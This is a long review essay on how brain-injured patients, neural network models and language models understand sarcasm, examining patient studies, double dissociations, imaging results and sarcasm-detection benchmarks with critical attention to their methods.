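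Sample size may also have contributed. If Rankin and colleagues' 20 frontotemporal patients and 13 healthy people had scored like Downey and colleagues', the difference on simple sarcasm would have been about three times its standard error, which a single comparison would usually detect. But researchers comparing six patient groups normally set a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and could then have missed the difference about half the time. Downey and colleagues' test was also coarse, with only three scenes of each kind and four questions about each scene, so misunderstanding one remark could lose someone a third of the marks.

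Results for Alzheimer's disease vary between tests too. *The importance of being apt* notes that patients understood sarcasm normally in both Rankin's and Kipps's studies. In a multiple-choice test by Maki and colleagues, patients did significantly worse than healthy people and tended to choose the literal interpretation. A diagnosis alone therefore doesn't reliably predict whether someone will understand sarcasm.

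### Damaged connections

In the stroke study that used remarks such as "This looks like a safe boat!", listeners had to rely on the voice alone. According to CBS News' *Oh, great*, the 24 participants, all of whom had had right-hemisphere strokes, judged whether each of 40 spoken sentences was sincere or sarcastic. Five had significant damage to the right sagittal stratum, which connects several areas of the brain, including some that process sound and vision.

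These five recognised about 22 per cent of the sarcastic sentences, compared with 50 per cent for the other patients. They also got fewer of the sincere sentences right, 57 per cent against 67.

The five did not take every sentence literally, or they would have got all the sincere ones right. Assuming they had to choose one answer or the other each time, they called 43 per cent of the sincere sentences sarcastic but only 22 per cent of the sarcastic ones. They may have heard a difference between the voices and misinterpreted it, although with only five people the pattern could easily be due to chance.

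The patients without this damage also did poorly. Argye Hillis, the study's senior researcher, said that people in general recognise about 90 per cent of sarcastic sentences. That is 40 percentage points more than the patients with an intact sagittal stratum recognised, while the two groups of patients differed by 28 points. Damage elsewhere in the right hemisphere, or some other effect of a stroke, must therefore account for much of the problem.

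The researchers tested eight bundles of fibres, along with age and education, and only damage to the sagittal stratum independently predicted the scores. That is a lot of predictors for 24 people. If none of the eight bundles mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one bundle passing the usual 5 per cent threshold.

CBS News nevertheless reported in its headline that scientists had found the brain's "sarcasm center". Discover rightly objected that the sagittal stratum isn't a centre. It is a bundle of fibres, and damage to it can disconnect healthy areas of the brain.

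*Elucidating White Matter Contributions to the Cognitive Architecture of Affective Prosody Recognition*, a later study of right-hemisphere strokes, links damage to this bundle, the sagittal stratum, with difficulty recognising features of prosody, an early step in hearing emotion in a voice. But the damage was not linked to how accurately people identified the emotion. Recognising sarcasm may depend more on these features than recognising emotion does, because a sarcastic speaker often makes only small vocal changes to a sentence that could also be sincere. According to the stroke researchers, those changes include a wider range of pitch, heavier stress, longer syllables and shorter pauses.

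Downey and colleagues also studied white matter, using scans that measure how water spreads through the brain. In healthy fibres, water moves mostly lengthwise, and damage lets it spread more freely. Across both patient groups, poor understanding of sarcasm was most strongly linked to damage in the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins the front of the temporal lobe to the lower part of the frontal lobe. In the patients with semantic dementia, whose temporal lobes had shrunk mostly on the left, the strongest link was still with a bundle on the right.

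They propose that the anterior temporal lobe processes the associations and emotional tone of what someone says, that the lower frontal lobe works out what the speaker means by that tone, and that the uncinate fasciculus carries information between the two in both directions. This would explain why damage to the temporal lobe, the frontal lobe or the connection between them can make people miss sarcasm. But Downey and colleagues warn that the same bundles serve many other abilities, so damage to them is not a specific sign of trouble with social understanding.

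Analysing simple and paradoxical sarcasm separately revealed no further bundles linked to either. If the uncinate fasciculus carried only information about tone, damage to it should have affected simple sarcasm more than paradoxical sarcasm, where the words also reveal what the speaker means. But with only three scenes of each kind, the test may have been too coarse to show the difference.

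## What selective damage shows about language and mind-reading

Many of the patients who missed sarcasm in these studies understood sincere remarks normally. The brain may have separate systems for understanding literal language and for working out what people think, with the injury or disease damaging only the second. A simpler explanation is that sarcasm is harder to understand than sincere speech.

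Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the same knee, but running puts more strain on it. Sarcasm might likewise require more of the same capacity that literal language uses. Suppose a listener needs 40 units of some general mental capacity to understand a literal remark and 70 to understand a sarcastic one. Anyone whose injury leaves between 40 and 70 units will understand literal remarks but miss sarcasm, wherever the injury is.

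A double dissociation is stronger evidence because it adds a patient with the reverse problem. If someone else could run but not walk, the strain of running couldn't explain both cases. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a well-known example from reading. Patient KT could read all the regular and made-up words on a test, but only 47 per cent of the irregular ones, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "tint". Another patient, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have two routes for reading, one that recognises whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

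Two patients can have opposite strengths even if they have the same kind of damage. Suppose one patient gets 90 per cent on task A and 80 on task B, while another gets 30 on A and 40 on B. The first patient is better at both tasks, so the second may just have more of the same damage. This can happen if performance on A starts higher and falls faster as the damage increases. We can rule this out only if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks.

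The reverse case for sarcasm would be someone who understands sarcastic remarks but not literal ones, which is hard to imagine. A listener who can't tell that "What lovely weather" praises the weather can't notice that the remark conflicts with the rain, although he might still hear that the speaker is annoyed. Researchers have instead looked for people who have lost much of their language but can still reason about other minds. These people would complete a double dissociation between language and theory of mind, but not between literal language and sarcasm, since understanding a sarcastic sentence normally takes both language and theory of mind.

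### Reasoning about minds without grammar

Some theorists have argued that people need grammar to think about other people's thoughts. A sentence like "She believes that he is on his way to work" puts one statement inside another, and a thought about a thought seems to have the same structure. If they are right, someone who loses grammar should fail false-belief tasks.

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported a counterexample, a patient who had severe difficulties with grammar after left-hemisphere damage but could still do first-order theory-of-mind tasks. They and a colleague described another such patient a year later. *Mind over grammar* (Siegal, 2001), a review, argued that adults with aphasia (language loss from brain damage) can reason about minds without explicit knowledge of grammar, and that studies of deaf children show that knowing grammar is not enough for such reasoning.

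Sarcasm raises the question of second-order inference, which *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (2006) examined in a third patient, PH. PH had trouble with sentences that put one statement inside another, but performed almost perfectly on first-order tasks and on a second-order task that used no words. PH could also judge how much certainty different mental-state words imply, so the case doesn't show that people can reason about beliefs without the vocabulary of thinking and knowing.

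False-belief tasks don't test whether someone can recognise what another person is trying to communicate. In *Communicating without a functioning language system*, Willems, Benn and colleagues (2011) came closer to testing this with four men who had severe aphasia. Three could produce only single words, and the fourth, ST, only social expressions such as "yes".

Each man played a computer game with an experimenter on a board of nine squares. One player, the Sender, knew where both tokens had to finish and which way they had to point, but the other, the Receiver, didn't. The Sender could communicate only by moving his own token, and a barrier kept the players from seeing each other. Healthy Senders usually move to the square where the Receiver should finish, pause there, and then go to their own square. The pause doesn't help the Sender reach his own square, so the Receiver can take it as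 a message.

The patients had practised moving the tokens, but nobody had taught them any signals or even told them that they needed to communicate. On the hardest trials, the Sender's token could not show which way the Receiver's should point. A circle, for instance, looks the same however it turns, so it can't show the direction of a triangle. The percentages of successful trials were:

| Patient | As Sender, all trials | As Sender, hardest trials | As Receiver, all trials |
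|---|---|---|---|
| JCB | 85 | 74 | 82 |
| SA | 66 | 36 | 81 |
| PR | 77 | 50 | 83 |
| ST | 80 | 76 | 79 |

Guessing would have succeeded on 3 to 12.5 per cent of trials. All four men also paused much longer on the Receiver's square than on other squares. ST, who had probably lost the most language, did best on the hardest trials. He sometimes moved his token back and forth between the Receiver's square and the one next to it to show the direction. Some Senders tried turning the circle. The Receiver couldn't see it turn, but the attempt shows that these Senders knew they had to communicate a direction.

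These men could evidently take account of what another player didn't know. It is less clear whether they used second-order inference, because the players saw after every trial whether they had succeeded and could have learned a rule that a pause marks the spot. In earlier experiments, healthy Senders paused for longer when they thought they were playing with a child, and paused differently when the Receiver already knew the answer. The patients always played with an adult who didn't know it, so they had no chance to show whether they would adjust in the same way. Willems and colleagues say the game involves only part of theory of mind.

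Other patients with language problems have done worse. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, 14 people with a degenerative disease that impairs grammar watched silent videos about false beliefs and judged whether each ending fitted the story. They were less accurate than healthy people, and those who had more trouble repeating complex sentences tended to score lower. Executive function also predicted their scores, though less strongly.

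This doesn't undermine PH's result. If adults needed grammar to reason about beliefs, PH should have failed. People with a progressive disease can fail for many reasons, since the disease may have damaged several abilities, and the study suggests that impairments in basic, non-social abilities explain the poor scores.

A stronger objection is that the successful patients may have kept much of their language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* points out that case studies of "severe aphasia" mostly describe people who have lost grammar but can still match single words to pictures. Such people may still talk to themselves silently. Patients who can't understand simple words do worse on reasoning problems, although these problems didn't test theory of mind. ST's case partly answers the objection, because he had profound difficulty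 with words as well as grammar, but even he understood some words for concrete things. The aphasia cases therefore show that adults can reason about minds without much grammar, but they don't show that adults can do so without language.

### Plaut's damaged network

Even a strong double dissociation may not mean there are two separate systems. David Plaut argued this using an artificial neural network, a program of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of their connections. Language models are also neural networks, though much larger and differently designed, so his result is relevant to them as well as to patients.

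After brain damage, some people often misread a word as another with a related meaning. One of them, PW, could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another, CAV, had the opposite problem and could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network with no separate part for either kind of word to challenge the obvious conclusion that the brain stores or processes them separately.

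Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, had described the network earlier. It reads a word in three steps. First, 32 units representing the letters send signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 units representing features of meaning, such as being alive or lasting for some time. This direct pathway may produce only a rough version of the meaning. The meaning units then exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which gradually pull the rough pattern towards the closest meaning the network has learned. Finally, a similar set of connections turns the meaning into speech sounds.

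The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Concrete words had an average of 18.2 features and abstract words only 4.7, on the theory that people can say more about concrete things than abstract ones. After training, the network pronounced all 40 words correctly.

Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections from one part of the network at a time, with 50 different lesions for each location and degree of damage. Damage to the direct pathway impaired abstract words more than concrete ones. Removing at least half of one set of connections in the clean-up pathway impaired concrete words more.

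The reason is that the clean-up units help more with concrete words, which have many features. If damage to the direct pathway produces a poor pattern for "tart", the clean-up units can often repair it. "Tact" has fewer features, so it depends more on the direct pathway. When the clean-up units are badly damaged, the network can still read many abstract words through the direct pathway alone, but it can't read most concrete words. Plaut and Shallice acknowledge that they built in the difference in the number of features. They did not assign either pathway to either kind of word, and the undamaged network read both kinds equally well.

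Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mainly about the word "module". The direct and clean-up pathways are different parts with different jobs, so it isn't surprising that damaging them has different effects. This seems right, but a researcher who saw only the reading scores could correctly infer that the network had two parts and still probably mislabel them "concrete" and "abstract". Patients who miss sarcasm might likewise have lost something that sarcasm relies on much more than literal speech does, such as the ability to keep the situation in mind, rather than a system for inferring intentions.

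Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network, in which letter units connected directly to meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words and copied each ten times to simulate 100 patients. They then removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections. Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always affected concrete words more.

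By their standard, damage to a single set of connections had produced a double dissociation. That standard is lenient, though, because it counts any network that did even slightly worse on one kind of word. Among 100 networks with random damage, a few will probably fall on the unusual side by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point about another network with a single mechanism, where the apparent double dissociations were just the two ends of a bell curve. The same could happen with patients, since the most striking cases are the ones that become famous.

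In a very small network, removing one unit can have a large and arbitrary effect. In 1995 Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that many apparent double dissociations disappeared when they used bigger networks, in which each unit contributed only a little to the output. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Plaut's networks had only ten units in each hidden layer. His main result is an average over many lesions and has a clear explanation, so it is unlikely to be an accident of this kind. The individual networks that went against the average are weaker evidence.

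Only a single dissociation remained in Bullinaria and Chater's larger networks. Regular items, which follow a common pattern, survived more damage than irregular ones. During training, each regular item strengthens the connections that other regular items need, so the network learns regular items early and its output for them is well above the threshold for a correct answer. It therefore takes more damage to make those answers wrong.

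These simulations did not involve sarcasm, but they suggest how it could be lost first without a separate system for intentions. Positive words usually express positive opinions, and sarcasm is an exception. If a single network learned both uses from the same texts, damage might therefore impair its understanding of sarcasm before its understanding of literal meaning.

Frequency complicates this, because a network can learn a very common exception better than a rare regular item. Bullinaria shows that the effects of frequency and regularity can combine to produce a strong double dissociation even when the damage is spread throughout a single system. A damaged language model might similarly still understand a stock sarcastic phrase such as "oh, great" but no longer understand some rare literal sentences. Researchers who compare sarcastic with literal remarks, in patients or models, need to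 match them for frequency.

Chater concludes that double dissociations are not a reliable general method for discovering how the mind is organised. But he thinks researchers can still learn from particular cases, and that even a single dissociation can be a serious problem for some models. WB's trouble with made-up words is one example, because Bullinaria's networks could reproduce KT's pattern but not WB's.

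### What brain imaging adds

If theory of mind and language are separate in healthy adults, they should also depend on at least partly different brain areas. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* scanned 43 people while they listened to stories, watched silent films about characters' thoughts, or heard a factual text. Activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked the stories and silent films closely, but the factual text only weakly. The language network responded more to material with words. These results fit the aphasia cases well.

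The separation is not complete, however. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 imaging studies, found that understanding sentences and thinking about minds in tasks without words share several brain areas, particularly in the left hemisphere. Part of this overlap may come from combining data from many people, which can make neighbouring areas look like one because the exact position of each network varies from person to person. The experiment with silent films avoided this by locating the networks in each person separately.

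Sarcasm seems to involve both the language network and the theory-of-mind network. In 2023 Miriam Hauptman, Idan Blank and Evelina Fedorenko pooled the results of earlier experiments and concluded that the two networks jointly support the understanding of non-literal language. Vassolo and colleagues cite this and three other meta-analyses, which together point most consistently to the medial prefrontal cortex and the left inferior frontal gyrus, towards the front of the brain's left side.

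In their own experiment, 18 people looked at pairs of cartoons like the one about the student who may or may not be paying attention. Both areas were more active for the sarcastic scenes, as was the left temporo-parietal junction, which researchers also associate with theory of mind. People identified both kinds of scene about equally often (72 per cent for sarcasm and 71 per cent for sincere remarks), so difficulty alone is less likely to explain the difference in brain activity.

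The evidence for theory of mind is weaker than it looks, though. The scan divides the brain into small cubes, and the medial prefrontal cluster covered only 21 of them, compared with 2,069 for the cluster around the temporo-parietal junction. Neither the medial prefrontal cluster nor the left inferior frontal gyrus appeared when Vassolo and colleagues compared sarcasm with pictures or sentences shown alone. There was also a large difference in visual areas, perhaps because the scenes and facial expressions had to change between the two versions.

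*Neural integration of affective prosodic and semantic cues* describes a larger experiment that used speech instead of pictures. In the scanner, 45 French speakers heard pairs of short remarks. One person might say in a flat voice that a player had lost a lot of money in the lottery, and another would reply, "He is lucky," in a negative tone. The experimenters could combine positive and negative situations, words and tones in eight ways, but they used only four:

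| Type of reply | Situation | Words | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, positive | Good | Positive | Positive |
| Sincere, negative | Bad | Negative | Negative |
| Sarcastic | Bad | Positive | Negative |
| Ironic praise | Good | Negative | Positive |

The listeners heard all the replies in five tasks. They rated how positive the tone was, how positive the words were, how ironic the reply was, how sarcastic it was, and how uncomfortable it might make the other person. The discomfort rating was the theory-of-mind task.

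Listeners could not completely ignore the tone when they rated the words alone. Positive and negative words differed by 2.74 points on a five-point scale when the tone was positive and by 2.58 when it was negative. The words had no such effect on ratings of the tone. The experimenters interpret this as a sign that tone dominates, but the tone changed the difference between positive and negative words by only 0.16 points. The tone also always matched the situation, so listeners may have been responding to the lost money rather than the voice.

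Ironic replies produced more activity than sincere ones in several areas associated with theory of mind and, most clearly, in the left inferior frontal gyrus. If this extra activity came from listeners inferring what the speaker meant, it should probably have been greater when they judged irony or discomfort than when they judged only the tone. In a direct comparison, the difference between ironic and sincere replies varied between tasks only in an early visual area. Listeners may have worked out the speaker's meaning automatically every time, or the brain may have been responding to the clash between words and tone, which was the same in all five tasks.

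Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a standard part of the theory-of-mind network, differed reliably between ironic and sincere replies when people rated the tone or the words, but not when they rated irony, sarcasm or discomfort. This result is particularly hard to explain by theory of mind, and the experimenters suggest that the region was helping people direct their attention.

The theory-of-mind network as a whole was more active during the last three tasks than during the first two, but this comparison combined ironic and sincere replies. The comparison shows that people use the network more when asked about irony or another person's feelings, but it doesn't show that they need the network to understand irony.

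The experimenters acknowledge that they can't tell whether a brain area was combining cues, responding to emotion or inferring thoughts. Testing the four combinations they left out might have helped. If the speaker says "He is lucky" about the losing player in a cheerful voice, the words clash with the situation but not with the tone. Areas that respond to a clash between words and tone should be less active, even if listeners still take the remark as ironic.

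Imaging experiments of this kind cannot show that an area is necessary. An area may be active because it helps listeners understand a remark, because it reacts once they have understood it, or because it does something else at the same time. Patient G.T. had lost much of the medial frontal tissue that is active in such experiments, yet still did well on theory-of-mind stories. Both sarcasm imaging experiments also found their clearest differences in the left hemisphere, whereas many of the patient studies attributed difficulties to damage in the right.

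### From patients to language models

The argument from patients to models has three premises:

- In people, understanding literal language and inferring what others think are separable abilities.
- A sarcasm test isolates the ability to infer what others think.
- When a model handles literal language but fails the test, its failure has the same cause as a patient's.

It would follow that the model can't infer what speakers think. In a more hopeful version of the argument, a model that passes the test must have the ability the patients lost.

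The claim that the abilities are separable has good support, at least for grammar and theory of mind in adults. PH's case is hard to explain otherwise, and the experiment with silent films also supports the claim. But more than two abilities may be involved. *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind*, a study of connections in the resting brain, argues that the skills people use to interpret remarks in conversation are partly separate from theory of mind, as Mazzarella and Noveck also proposed.

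Adults who can reason about minds without grammar may still have needed grammar to develop that ability as children. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* suggests that this is why the two are related in children. The difference between developing an ability and using it matters for a language model, which learns nearly everything from text. Even if the two abilities are separable in adults, training on text might produce both together, only one, or some mixture that corresponds to neither.

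Most sarcasm tests do not isolate theory of mind, because people can pass many of them by matching cues, or fail them because of poor memory or trouble recognising emotion.

The claim about a shared cause is the weakest because it assumes that all patients who miss sarcasm do so for the same reason, but the studies suggest several. Someone with semantic dementia may have lost the concept of sarcasm, while someone with a head injury may see that a speaker is insincere but think she is being polite. A model could fail for other reasons, such as having seen few sarcastic remarks in training or not having access to the tone of voice and facial expression that made the remark clear to people. Most patients could also understand sarcasm before their illness or injury, whereas a model that fails may never have had the ability.

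The network experiments show that a pattern of scores is weak evidence about its cause. In Malharin and colleagues' networks, damage to the same connections made some networks worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete ones. Those networks had just two sets of connections, and the cause is certainly no easier to identify when comparing a human brain with a language model.

The hopeful version of the argument has the same problem. Even if patients fail sarcasm tests because they can't infer intentions, a model may pass them by matching cues instead.

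Even if these objections are right, a model's success with literal language is not evidence that it will understand sarcasm, because people can follow literal speech and still miss sarcasm. This holds whether sarcasm depends on a separate system or is only harder. The patients' mistakes are also useful for designing tests, which can record whether a model takes a sarcastic remark literally or as a lie.

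Researchers can also damage a model by switching off chosen parts, then compare it with an intact copy. This comparison is cleaner than any possible with a patient, but Plaut's network gives reason to interpret the results cautiously. Its clean-up units mattered more for concrete words, even though they cleaned up the meanings of all words.

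## How language models handle written sarcasm

To test a language model on sarcasm, researchers need remarks they already know are sarcastic. Neuropsychologists wrote their own stories, so they could decide what each speaker meant. Researchers who study models have mostly used social media posts, where only the writer knows for certain whether a post is sarcastic. Some rely on a tag the writer added, some ask other people to judge the posts, and a few ask the writer.

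### Tags, readers and authors

Tags are the easiest source of labels. Many Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s", and the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus (SARC) contains 1.3 million comments that users marked as sarcastic this way. But according to *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018), the tagged comments are essentially those that users thought readers might misunderstand. Obvious sarcasm therefore often goes untagged, and a detector that recognises it is scored as wrong.

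Researchers have used hashtags such as #sarcasm to identify sarcastic tweets. Oprea and Magdy (2019) point out in *iSarcasm* that this method would count "#sarcasm annoys me!" as sarcastic. They also looked at an older collection of tweets that annotators had read without the hashtags. The annotators judged only 345 of the 831 tweets that had carried a sarcasm hashtag to be sarcastic. Many of the hashtags may have marked something else, or the sarcasm may have been hard to see without them. We can't tell which from the annotators' judgments, because the annotators didn't know what the writers had meant.

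Oprea and Magdy therefore asked Twitter users to label their own past tweets. Each user supplied one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones, explained why the first was sarcastic, and rewrote it to make the same point sincerely. After several checks, the collection had 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others, none with a sarcasm hashtag. A detector trained only on tagged tweets would have had no examples of untagged sarcasm labelled as sarcasm.

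A linguist then sorted the 777 sarcastic tweets. Only 324 both contradicted the facts and criticised the person they addressed, which comes closest to sarcasm in the strict sense. The others included irony with no obvious target, satire and exaggeration, so the "sarcasm" collection covers verbal irony more broadly.

One of the tweets thanks a novelist for being so entertaining at a book signing. The person who posted it explained that the novelist had berated them there, which nobody could learn from the tweet. A reader who takes the tweet as sincere may be good at inferring intentions but not know what happened at the signing.

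To test how well outsiders recognise intended sarcasm, Oprea and Magdy had three people label each of 459 tweets and took the majority view. These readers recognised 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, but they also labelled 50 tweets sarcastic that were not meant that way. Researchers usually combine the two kinds of error in an F-score, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of sarcastic tweets that the readers found, here 0.70) and precision (the share of tweets they labelled sarcastic that really were, here 0.55). The readers' F-score was 0.62 out of a possible 1.

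Sarcasm detectors did much worse on the same tweets. The best of seven had scored 0.874 on tweets labelled by hashtag, but it scored 0.364 against labels from the people who wrote the tweets. It found 79 per cent of the sarcastic tweets, but fewer than a quarter of the tweets it labelled sarcastic actually were. A program that labelled every tweet sarcastic would have scored 0.32, and two of the seven detectors scored no higher.

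Some of this fall is arithmetic, because only about a fifth of the tweets in the test were sarcastic. In a collection where half the posts are sarcastic, as in several of the older ones, labeling every post sarcastic would earn an F-score of 0.67. The paper also leaves unclear whether the detectors were retrained on the authors' labels before the test. If they weren't, both the collection and the definition of a correct answer were new to them.

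Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, made a cleaner comparison by collecting both kinds of label for the same remarks. Their volunteers imagined themselves in a series of situations with a man called Steve and typed what they would say to him. In one, Steve gives them a watering can for their birthday although they own no plants, and someone replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." After writing all their replies, the volunteers rated how sarcastic each one had been, and other people then rated the same replies.

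They used these replies to train three detectors, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are small language models that researchers adapt to sort texts into categories. The detectors had F-scores between 0.69 and 0.73 when trained and tested on the outside readers' labels, and between 0.65 and 0.68 with the authors' labels. An author's intention is somewhat harder to predict than a reader's judgment, which makes sense because the reader and the detector have only the same text to go on. But the difference was at most 0.05, so most of the collapse on the authors' tweets must have another cause, such as the missing background or the small share of sarcastic examples.

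### What detectors learn from the wording

A detector that had learned to infer what speakers intend should also work on remarks from new sources, since debaters and sitcom characters both say things they don't believe. Jang and Frassinelli trained detectors on each of four collections and tested them on the others. Half the remarks in each collection were sarcastic, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

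| Source of the training remarks | Who labelled them | F-score on the same source | F-score on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online debate forums | Outside readers | 0.77–0.80 | 0.37–0.54 |
| Replies to Steve | Authors or outside readers | 0.65–0.73 | 0.39–0.59 |
| Television comedies | Outside viewers | 0.43–0.63 | 0.35–0.53 |
| Tweets | Authors | 0.41–0.59 | 0.34–0.59 |

The detectors trained on debates did best when tested on the same collection. They agreed with the readers' labels about as well as the readers had agreed with one another on one part of that collection. On other collections, the same detectors mostly did no better than chance. Training one detector on all the collections together didn't solve the problem either.

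To find out what the detectors had learned, Jang and Frassinelli compared sarcastic remarks that BERT recognised only after training on the same collection with remarks that it recognised only after training on the others. They counted 17 types of words in each set. In the debates, the first set had more angry words and swearing, more online abbreviations such as "lol" and more hesitations such as "umm". In the television comedies, it had more words about family and achievement, possibly because the characters in one of the programmes, *The Big Bang Theory*, often talk about success. Among the replies to Steve, the distinguishing words were "yes", "ok" and expressions such as "oh my god".

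These are surface cues. Swearing may well go with sarcasm in an argument about gun control, but someone who thanks Steve for a useless present has no reason to swear. A word count can't prove that the detector relied on those words, because they may accompany something else that it used, but the count is consistent with the failure to transfer. It is also consistent with how little the detectors gained from reading the description of the situation as well as the reply to Steve, which raised their scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. They evidently achieved most of their score from the wording of the reply, without knowing about the watering can or the plants. The experimenters simply joined the two texts together, and the detectors might have made more use of the description if it had been presented differently.

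Larger models also improve with training on a particular collection. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) reports that GPT models did significantly better on political comments from Reddit after such training, and that a trained version of Meta's Llama 2 did best of all. The authors warn against generalising from this single collection. Because the test comments came from the same forum as the training comments, the results don't show whether the models became better at detecting sarcasm or learned what people who argue about politics on Reddit tend to tag as sarcastic.

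### A screening test for children

Yakura gave language models the Metaphor and Sarcasm Scenario Test, which was designed to screen children for Asperger syndrome. The test has five items on metaphor and five on sarcasm. A model that did well on metaphor and badly on sarcasm would show the same pattern as the children the test was designed to identify.

Each sarcasm item consists of a scene, a remark and a question about what the speaker thinks. In one, an old man's garden is unkempt and overgrown. An old lady walks in and says, "oh, what a beautiful garden it is!" The test-taker has to choose whether she thinks the garden is tidy, lovely, messy or spacious, or answer "Don't know". None of the six models chose the right answer, "messy", and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose "lovely".

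| Test-taker | Metaphor (out of 5) | Sarcasm (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0, 12 billion parameters | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 |
| 199 children aged 8 to 10 (average) | 4.1 | 3.3 |

A model's size is roughly measured by how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has. Larger models understood more metaphors, up to about the level of the children, but not more sarcasm. Even a group of 66 children with an Asperger diagnosis had averaged 1.8 on the sarcasm items, more than any of the models. Yakura concluded that training on more text improves a model's command of language but may not give it the emotional understanding that sarcasm requires. He also wondered whether training models to avoid biased answers makes them less likely to infer people's subjective judgements.

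Five items are too few to support much of this. If the two halves of the test were equally hard for GPT-4 and it got five of the ten items right, at least four of those five would still be on the metaphor side about one time in ten. Yakura ran no statistical tests. The larger models also didn't always get right what smaller ones did. Three models, including the smallest, answered the sixth question correctly, but GPT-4 got it wrong. Its only correct answer on the sarcasm side was to a different item, which every other model missed.

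The combined results for all six models are harder to attribute to luck. The models gave 15 correct answers out of 30 on metaphor but only five out of 30 on sarcasm, slightly fewer than random guessing would give. But the models had learned from similar kinds of text, and the same features of the same five questions may have misled them, so the 30 answers are not independent evidence.

The garden item is ambiguous because some people like overgrown gardens, and the old lady in the story could be one of them. The story also omits whom she was talking to and whether that person could see the weeds. A test-taker who picks "lovely", which is nearly a synonym of the word she used, may have missed the sarcasm or may have taken her at her word about a matter of taste. Most children presumably choose "messy" because they recognize the kind of story it is.

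### Why the same models do better on other tests

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues published a much larger comparison of models and people in *Nature Human Behaviour*, in which GPT-4 understood irony at least as well as the people did. A model is unlikely to have had the ability in one study and lacked it in the other, so the items, the instructions or the scoring must have made a difference.

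*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven models on seven tasks, including irony, metaphor, white lies and indirect requests, and compared their results with those of 374 people. Each task had between 20 and 40 items. One of the models was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which belongs to the same GPT-3.5 family as one of the models that failed the screening test.

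In one irony item, Stefan and Kim are fighting in the back of a car on holiday, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The question is what he wanted to convey. The options are that he doesn't want to listen to his children arguing, that he enjoys hearing them fight, that the air conditioning is keeping them cool, and that he has remembered his wife's birthday.

This item is easier than the garden item for a reason that has little to do with irony. Almost no father enjoys hearing his children fight, so a model could reject the literal answer without considering what he said, whereas the old lady might actually like a wild garden. The wording of the question also matters, because asking what a speaker "wanted to convey" suggests that the remark may mean more than its words. In the screening test, the question is only what the old lady thinks, and it comes immediately after her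 quoted opinion.

Hu and colleagues also scored their models more carefully. They measured how much probability each model gave to each answer number and repeated every item with the options in five different orders, so that a preference for the second option, say, would not raise or lower a model's score. On the screening test, each model has only one recorded answer to each question, and one wrong choice loses it a fifth of the marks.

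With these items and this scoring, the largest models did better than chance on irony, but it was still one of their three weakest tasks, along with jokes and replies that ignore the question. Hu and colleagues suggest that all three involve a speaker breaking a social expectation, and that the models may not represent such expectations well. Irony was relatively hard for models of that generation in both studies, but the results differ on whether the models could handle it at all. The larger and better controlled study deserves more weight on that question.

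### The mistakes models make

The wrong answers are informative because each corresponds to a different kind of error. When people got an item wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning and rarely the irrelevant options. Text-davinci-002 had the same pattern, though it chose the literal meaning more often than people did. Some mid-performing models chose the literal answer more often than the correct one, while the weakest, such as GPT-2, chose roughly at random. The better models therefore understood what the sentences literally meant but failed at a later step.

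Choosing the literal answer looks like the mistake made by the head-injured patients who took Mark's praise for the football game literally. But the options limit what we can learn from the resemblance. When Channon and colleagues let patients answer freely, a more typical mistake was to explain the remark as politeness, and none of the options here is that the father is being polite. A model that missed the irony and thought he was putting on a brave face for the children would have to choose another answer, and the literal one is the only sensible choice left.

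The models also tended to do worse on the irony items that people found hard. Hu and colleagues think models and people may both respond to hints in the stories, such as a sentence saying that a character is angry. If so, some of the items require very little inference.

The researchers then removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell more on irony than on any other task, both for the three best models and for people, which shows that the larger models were using contextual cues and not just the tone of the wording. The detectors tested on the replies to Steve, by contrast, scored nearly as well without knowing the situation.

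Hu and colleagues also tested the models after shuffling the sentences of each story and, in another version, the individual words, leaving the question and answers intact. The models still did reasonably well on most tasks, and only metaphor suffered noticeably. A jumble that contains "fighting", "children" and "pleasant" still shows that something nice was said about something unpleasant, but it no longer reliably shows who saw what or who said what to whom. A model that can answer from the jumble can't be depending on those facts, at least for that item. Hu and colleagues didn't give the shuffled stories to people, so we don't know how well a person could do on them.

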